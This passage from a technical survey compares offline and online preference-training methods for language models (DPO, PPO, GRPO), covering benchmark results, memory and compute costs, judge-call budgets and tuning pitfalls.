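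Zhang and colleagues object that both studies overlooked the quality of the reward model. They add that in some of the comparisons, including Tajwar's, the reward model was trained on many more human preference labels than offline DPO was, so an online method's win may be due to the extra labels.

### The same reward model, with and without fresh samples

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest test of fresh samples. It gave every method the same judge and varied how often the model writing the responses was replaced with the latest policy. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. Online DPO replaced it after every training step, and the paper's "semi-online" DPO did so every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

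Separate experiments on chat and maths both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that had already been through preference training. The chat experiment used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst for each prompt. For maths, a program checked the final answers. GRPO used the same reward model and answer checker but trained on every response in a group.

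| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Length-adjusted win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

(Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. An older version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval results in the table and GPT-4o the Arena-Hard results.)

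Training on fresh samples raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points, the Arena-Hard score by 12 and maths accuracy by 5. The reward model can't explain these gains because offline DPO used it too. DPO and GRPO did about equally well online, with GRPO slightly behind in maths, behind on AlpacaEval and ahead on Arena-Hard.

Much of PPO's advantage over DPO in earlier comparisons may have come from training on its own samples, which DPO can also do. This is an inference from results with GRPO, a close relative of PPO, because Lanchantin and colleagues didn't run PPO.

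The samples didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In maths, updating the sampling model every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it every step. For chat, updating it every 5 or 10 steps worked nearly as well as every step, but training with updates every 100 steps was unstable at the settings used. Since 32 steps covered all 1,000 chat prompts, updating every 100 steps meant going through the prompts about three times with an outdated sampling model.

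Online DPO was also harder to run than DPO's reputation suggests. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it. In maths, freezing the reference policy made responses more likely to shrink to almost nothing. Updating it helped, much as it had with PPO in 2024.

### High win rates and a loss in maths

The size of the chat gains is somewhat suspect. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online DPO model won 62.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large, won 43.5%. But the same chat training cut the smaller model's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while the larger model scored 67.2%.

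The reward model scored long answers more highly, and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing the final checkpoint with a length-corrected reward, and AlpacaEval's win rate also adjusts for length. Neither correction would account for other features that both the reward model and the GPT-4 judges happen to score highly, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. A policy that trains on its own samples has more chances to pick up such features, so part of the 30-point gain may come from over-optimisation that also raises the benchmark score.

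The loss in maths came from training only on chat, so it isn't evidence against online training in general. When the researchers mixed maths problems with the chat prompts and used the program to check the maths answers, online DPO reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. Each score is about as good as the one from training on that task alone.

The experiment also doesn't show how best to use a fixed number of human labels. Athene-RM-8B was trained on comparisons collected for another project, and even the offline runs used its scores in place of human labels. A developer with only a few thousand comparisons would have to train a much less reliable reward model.

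### How much the loss function matters

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried training on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response instead of a single pair, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. Neither made much difference. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that DPO and SimPO performed alike in offline training once both were well tuned. Repeating the process with new responses consistently improved results. The quality of the reward model was critical in online training, and the paper recommends this approach when a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available. If there is enough money for human labels, it recommends collecting a new dataset in each round and training offline on that.

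The largest attempt to compare many losses under equal conditions produced more complicated results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the same code, training problems and optimiser throughout. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems. The online method was SGRPO, a version of GRPO.

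| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| Offline DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| Offline SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

SGRPO beat offline DPO by nearly nine points at 1.5 billion parameters, and the results varied by less than a point across repeated runs. It was slightly behind DPO at 0.5 billion. Li didn't run online methods on the two larger models, so the paper's main finding, that rankings reverse as models grow, applies only to offline methods. We don't know from this study whether the online advantage holds at 7 billion.

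Online training alone wasn't enough to beat offline DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%, both well below offline DPO, although these scores came from earlier checkpoints. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of only about one point. That fits most of the 20 versions of DPO in the study, none of which significantly beat the original, but it clearly doesn't hold for SimPO or the three versions of GRPO.

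SimPO's results illustrate how equal settings can be unfair. Its loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, multiplies the difference by $\beta$ and subtracts a margin $\gamma$. Li set $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. To meet the margin, the difference would have to reach

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}=\frac{0.5}{0.1}=5$$

which means that a typical token in the winner must be about $e^5\approx150$ times as likely as one in the loser. Fluent answers can't differ by that much, so the loss keeps pushing almost as hard at the end of training as at the start. SimPO's last place on the small models and first place on the largest might look quite different with settings chosen for it.

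Much of the difference on GSM8K also came from whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model got 62.9% of answers right under lenient marking but only 10.7% under strict marking. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of problems, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5, and SGRPO came fourth out of five. SGRPO's nine-point lead over DPO on GSM8K may therefore be due more to learning the format than to better reasoning.

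*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) finds almost no difference between the main methods on small models. Its scores cover eight kinds of task, including maths, coding and writing.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.23 |

We can't conclude from this that the methods are equally good. Training changed the average score by at most 0.15 in either direction, which is too little to show whether one method works better than the other.

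### The results side by side

The table below lists the winner of each main comparison and whether it used a reward model and fresh samples. It includes the experiments by Swamy and colleagues (2025) and by Zhang and colleagues in which every method learned from the same preference labels. The winning margins come from different benchmarks, so they aren't comparable between studies.

| Study | Winner and loser | Lead | Did the winner have a reward model? | Did it have fresh samples? | Main confounder |
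|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO over PPO | 4 points, summaries | No | No | PPO's tuning and the judge's prompt |
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* | PPO over DPO | Ahead on dialogue and code | For dialogue | Yes | Test cases gave near-perfect rewards for code |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | PPO over DPO | Up to 2.5 points, maths | Yes | Yes | Both factors changed together |
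| Swamy and colleagues (2025) | Online over offline DPO | 6 points, summaries | Yes | Yes | Both factors changed together |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Online over offline DPO | 30 points, AlpacaEval | Yes, and so did the loser | Yes | Judges may share the reward model's tastes |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Online over offline DPO | 5 points, Math500 | No, a program checked answers | Yes | No human preferences involved |
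| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | SGRPO over DPO | 9 points, GSM8K | No, answers are checkable | Yes | Learning the answer format |
| Zhang and colleagues, soft labels | DPO with a reward model over plain DPO | 5 points, chat | Yes | No | A simulated rater |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-ranked samples | Iterative over offline DPO | 3.5 points, chat | No | Yes | Repeated rounds of training |
| Zhang and colleagues, both | Iterative over offline DPO | 9 points, chat | Yes | Yes | Repeated rounds of training |

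The evidence most strongly supports using fresh samples. Eight of the ten winning methods used them, and in the chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, adding them produced a large gain with the same reward model. One of the two exceptions came from the 2023 comparison, where PPO was probably badly tuned.

The last three rows come from one experiment and cover every combination of the two factors. The reward model helped at least as much as fresh samples did, which is a reason not to dismiss it. But the policy had only 2.8 billion parameters, a larger reward model replaced the human raters, and only the fresh-sample runs had several rounds, so this evidence is much weaker than the neat design suggests.

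The benefit of fresh samples also depends on the quality of the judge. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the training labels, iterative training with the resulting reward model made the policy much worse than the starting model. In the experiments where fresh samples did best, the judge was either a strong reward model or a program that checked the answers.

None of the comparisons between methods with and without a reward model used both the same human labels and the same computing time. When the labels were equal, the online method used more computation because it had to generate and score new responses. A developer with a fixed computing budget could have used that extra time to train a larger policy or search more widely for good DPO settings.

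### Online training without a reward model

Online training on preferences without a reward model has the least evidence in the table. It appears in only one row, where the policy ranked its own samples by its implicit reward. The two maths rows also used fresh samples and no learned reward model, but their answers were checked by a program, which is more reliable than any model of human preferences.

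Guo and colleagues trained language models this way, using another language model to choose between the policy's samples. They reported in 2024 that human raters preferred the results to those of both offline direct methods and RLHF. The judge model added knowledge of its own, so the comparison doesn't show what the same human labels would have achieved with a reward model.

Other experiments in this group mostly compare online methods with each other. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with labels from an 8-billion-parameter preference model. In its online tests, combining corrections for corrupted labels, over-optimisation and long answers gave the best result. All the competing methods were other forms of online DPO, so the test doesn't show whether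 a reward model would have been a better or worse judge. Tiapkin and colleagues likewise compared their self-play method with online DPO and online IPO, using the same pairwise judge for each.

A more informative experiment would train a reward model and a preference model on the same human comparisons, then use each to evaluate new samples from the same starting policy. None of the studies in the table did this. Such an experiment would show whether online training needs a scalar reward or only a reliable way to tell which of two responses is better.

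## What does each route cost to build and run?

Offline DPO takes the least engineering and compute, because it trains one network on stored responses. Online methods also have to generate new responses and judge them, and PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, which roughly doubles the memory needed. DPO has few settings, but they can still need a lot of tuning, and a poor choice can ruin a run. When a program can check the answers, some developers don't use preference data at all.

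### The networks in memory

Offline DPO needs the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy's log-probabilities for the stored responses never change, so a developer can compute them once and then unload the reference policy.

PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network, which predicts the final score of an unfinished response. PPO makes a token more likely if the result was better than the value network predicted.

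GRPO has no value network and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that JetBrains used for its coding model. It subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. If 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are right, each right answer gets $1-3/15=0.8$ and each wrong one $0-4/15\approx-0.27$. Every token in an answer gets the same number, so GRPO can't identify which step went wrong, whereas a good value network could.

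To estimate memory, suppose every network has 7 billion parameters and the developer trains all the weights with the Adam optimiser. Each trained parameter usually takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for the weight. A trained network therefore takes 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB.

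| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Generates responses | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference policy | No | 126 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference policy, reward model | Yes | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | Yes | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program and no KL penalty | Policy | None | Yes | 112 GB |
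| Online DPO | Policy | Reference policy, judge | Yes | 140 GB |
| SPO with PPO | Policy, value network | Judge | Yes | 238 GB |
| SPO without a value network | Policy | Judge | Yes | 126 GB |

These totals leave out the memory used to process the text. While generating, a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 stores about 0.5 MB per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens take another 34 GB. A developer can free memory on the training machines by running the judge on other machines or paying a provider for its verdicts.

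The difference in memory use between DPO and PPO matters on real hardware. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, using machines with eight H100 GPUs. Their software divided the gradients and optimiser data among the GPUs but kept a full copy of the weights on each. By the assumptions above, DPO would need about 40 GB per GPU with this setup, and PPO about 80 GB, which is all the memory an H100 normally has. The PPO figure fits their decision to move the reference policy and reward model to ordinary computer memory for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs.

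### The training loops

The core of DPO fits in a few lines:

```
for x, y_w, y_l in preference_pairs:
    gain_w = logp(policy, x, y_w) - logp(reference, x, y_w)
    gain_l = logp(policy, x, y_l) - logp(reference, x, y_l)
    loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * (gain_w - gain_l))
    update(policy, loss)
```

Here is a simple version of SPO for language models, where `compare` returns 1 if the judge prefers the first response and −1 if it prefers the second:

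```
for x in prompts:
    y = [sample(policy, x) for i in range(k)]
    for i in range(k):
        reward[i] = mean(compare(x, y[i], y[j])
                         for j in range(k) if j != i)
    loss = -mean(reward[i] * logp(policy, x, y[i])
                 for i in range(k))
    update(policy, loss)
```

This version uses the most basic reinforcement-learning update, which raises the probability of responses in proportion to their rewards and doesn't need a value network. Each win for one response is a loss for another, so if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the order of the responses, the rewards for each prompt add up to zero. The group average that GRPO would subtract is then already zero.

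The two loops are about equally long, but most of the work happens inside `sample` and `compare`. DPO can run in ordinary fine-tuning software, while an online method needs a fast text generator that always has recent weights.

Reinforcement learning can require a lot of infrastructure, as the training code for JetBrains' Mellum 2 model shows. One group of machines updates the policy, and a larger group generates responses. The generators receive new weights after each update, and the trainer accepts responses up to two updates old. A separate set of services checks the answers. Kojic and colleagues also had to distinguish answers that can't be scored, which earn zero, from temporary checker failures, after which the system tries again. Otherwise, a server fault would give good answers a zero and teach the policy to avoid them.

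### How many times the judge has to answer

Scoring 8 responses takes 8 calls to a reward model. Comparing every pair takes $8\times7/2=28$ calls to a judge, or 56 if each pair is presented in both orders to reduce position bias.

Each comparison is also longer than a reward model's input, because it includes two responses instead of one. With a 500-token prompt and 1,000-token responses, a reward model processes 12,000 tokens to score all 8 responses, and a judge processes 70,000 to compare all 28 pairs. If the judge writes out its reasoning, it also generates 28 explanations.

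Developers can reduce the number of comparisons in several ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one response at random as a pivot and compares the others with it in both orders. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the best, worst and median of those that have already arrived, which also avoids a long wait at the end while the slowest response is compared with all the others. *ArenaRL* (2026) tests five kinds of tournament and favours a seeded knockout, because random draws can eliminate good responses early.

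| Scheme | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 12 | 56 | 240 |
| One pivot, both orders | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Up to three earlier opponents each | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| One knockout, without seeding rounds | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Scoring each response once, instead of comparing every pair, saves more calls as the number of responses per prompt grows. JetBrains trained Mellum 2 on 256 prompts per step with 16 responses each. Comparing every pair would have taken 30,720 calls per step, against 4,096 for scoring each response once.

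Fewer comparisons make the rewards noisier. If a response would beat 4 of the other 7 but is compared with only 3 of them, chosen at random, its measured win rate has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. These errors average out over many prompts, but training may need more prompts to make the same progress.

If the judge only picks a winner and its verdicts are consistent, comparing every response with a pivot that is the best or worst of the set doesn't distinguish the others, because they all get the same result. With 8 responses and a randomly chosen pivot, this happens a quarter of the time. In a knockout, a cycle in the judge's preferences makes the result depend on the draw. The response in the cycle that avoids its stronger opponent longest has the advantage, although this evens out over many random draws.

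People can't compare outputs between training steps, so they have to label them in batches. Swamy and colleagues note that SPO's guarantee allows this if each batch is at most of order $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of training rounds. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons would need about 100 batches of 100, which is far more rounds of labelling than a fixed dataset requires.

### Do more comparisons give a better policy?

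*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long research reports. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could search the web, wrote 8 reports per prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them using a rubric, a list of criteria that GPT-4o wrote for each question. In the knockouts below, a report earned a point for each round it won, and the researchers repeated the knockout with new draws. Before this training, the policy scored 32.1 on the benchmark.

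| Source of the reward | Comparisons per prompt | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | None | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Every pair | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

After two passes, a single knockout did as well as comparing every pair, with a quarter of the calls. It is otherwise hard to choose a number of knockouts from these results, because the scores vary widely with no clear trend. Three knockouts gave the best score in the table after one pass but the worst of any knockout setting after two.

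The experiment isn't strong evidence that comparing is better than scoring, either. Yang and colleagues report that their best tournament beat the strongest alternative by 4.5 points, but they measured that lead against comparing every pair, which reached 50.6. GDPO, which scored each report separately on every criterion in the rubric, did slightly better at 50.7. The tournament also had ten settings to choose from, and the same 72-billion-parameter model judged both the training reports and the final results.

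A developer can also train the judge on comparisons and then have it score responses one at a time. *IRPM* (2026) does this with a language model, extending Bradley-Terry training, to avoid the computation that pairwise verdicts require during reinforcement learning. The judge is then a reward model again, so it needs 8 calls instead of 28 to judge 8 responses, but it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

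### Why PPO is hard to reproduce

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of their summarisation pipeline, many of which can cause a failure without producing an error message.

One example is the token that marks the end of a response. Their reward model learns a score only at that token, and its outputs elsewhere are meaningless and almost always negative. If a response reaches the length limit without ending, the model has no valid score for it, so the code assigns −1. Many programs also use the end token as padding to make texts equally long. Training then usually ignores the real end token along with the padding, so the policy never learns to stop.

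Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, interferes with PPO. PPO limits each update using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but with dropout the same network gives different probabilities each time. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled dropout.

Mellum 2 had a similar problem for a different reason. Its trainer and text generator can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, mainly because small numerical differences can change which 8 of the 64 subnetworks in each layer process the token. The developers ignore a token if the ratio of the two probabilities falls outside 0.5 to 5. This kind of fault can still occur with GRPO, even though it doesn't use PPO's value network.

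Huang and colleagues start PPO's value network from the reward model's weights so that its early predictions are useful. They also rescale the differences between actual and predicted results within each batch, a step called whitening. Whitening the rewards themselves is optional, and it made the summaries shorter.

With these details in place, PPO needed less tuning than people often expect. The researchers used one learning rate for fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO at all three model sizes, without searching for better values, and repeated each run with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 rated summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

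However, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model failed badly. They earned a higher learned reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the text ran dozens of words together without spaces. A developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen these runs.

PPO also used much more computation. It generated a million summaries and used each in four updates, so the policy processed 4 million summaries in training. One pass of DPO over the same project's 92,858 preference pairs involves about 186,000 summaries, less than a twentieth as many. The researchers took the figure of a million from OpenAI's original work and didn't test whether fewer would be enough. The gap is smaller for online DPO. In the chatbot experiment by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds of iterative DPO took about three times as long as offline DPO.

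### How simple DPO is to tune

Huang and colleagues list 14 settings for PPO and 5 for DPO, and PPO also needs a reward model with its own settings. But DPO is sensitive to at least $\beta$, the learning rate and the source of the preference pairs.

$\beta$ determines how far the policy moves before the loss has little further effect on it. The weight on a pair's gradient falls to about a tenth of its initial value when the implicit reward gap reaches 3. To reach that gap, the preferred response must gain 30 points of log-probability relative to the rejected one at $\beta=0.1$, and 300 at $\beta=0.01$. The best value can be hard to guess. In the audio experiment by Stylianou and colleagues, the larger model did far better at 0.5 than at 0.1 or 1.

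The learning rate matters because DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response. If an update makes each token in a 500-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. A rate that is safe for short summaries may therefore be too high for long answers. The number of updates matters too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a policy with a weak penalty can start to get worse well before the end of one pass through the data.

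Huang and colleagues trained DPO with the same learning rate, batch size and data order as their reward model, and DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on new pairs at every model size. They suggest that DPO is harder to optimise because it has to change many token probabilities, while a reward model can adjust one output layer. They used only one value of $\beta$, 0.05, so a different $\beta$ or learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

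The large gains from fresh samples in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment suggest that the source of the pairs may matter more than either number. Changing $\beta$ cannot add responses that the dataset lacks. Collecting better pairs can easily take more work than writing the training code, and it requires the same text generator and judge as the other online methods.

DPO is simpler to program than PPO and much easier to debug, because a developer can check its loss on a single stored preference pair. It still needs several trial runs and an independent measure of quality to choose among them. Each trial takes less compute than with PPO, so a developer can run more of them.

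### What developers have used

DPO spread quickly among open models. By early 2024, Huang and colleagues listed Zephyr 7B, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model and Mixtral 8x7B as models trained with it. Two developers' reports from 2026 instead describe GRPO, with very different sources of reward. Two reports are too few to show which source is more common, but they give the reasons for using each.

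JetBrains trained Mellum 2 mainly with programmatic rewards, on prompts covering code, maths, tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions. Programs run tests on the code, compare mathematical answers with the correct ones and check whether structured outputs follow the required format. Kojic and colleagues explain that every prompt has an unambiguous check, so they don't have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". But they also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so they still rely partly on learned judgment.

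Programmatic rewards need no preference labels because they replace human preferences with a rule, not because they learn those preferences more efficiently. A test suite can check whether code works on the tested cases, but not whether people find the code readable or the explanation helpful. The developer needs another rule for anything else they care about.

JetBrains trained one version of Mellum 2 to reason at length before answering and another to answer directly. In an early run, the direct version began to write out its reasoning anyway, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The checker did not penalise this, because the final answers could still be right. The developers then reduced the reward for a correct answer according to how many such words it contained. In maths answers near the end of training, the average number of these words fell from 7.3 to 0.6. The new rule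 in effect encoded a preference for brevity, which a rater could have expressed by choosing the shorter answer.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on open-ended requests with a language model as the main source of reward. This judge compares each response with a fixed anchor response, so 8 responses need only 8 calls. All responses to a prompt appear in the same position relative to the anchor. If position adds the same amount to every score, GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group average, so the judge doesn't need to compare each pair in both orders. Because each response gets a single score, its result against the anchor, this method can't represent a cycle of preferences among the policy's own responses.

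Beam's developers also tried having the judge score each response alone, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Using the judge's internal confidence in its preference as the reward worked badly too, because tiny or nonexistent differences in quality earned nearly the maximum reward. The judge also favoured longer answers, so the developers subtracted a penalty for length, much as JetBrains had to penalise unwanted reasoning.

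The judge still caused expensive failures. In the first version of the training recipe, quality on a separate set of comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The second version stopped improving early, and only the final one improved throughout training. Better fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the starting model's estimated win rate against a fixed opponent from 24% to 37%. A budget for this route has to include failed runs and repeated fine-tuning as well as memory and judge calls.
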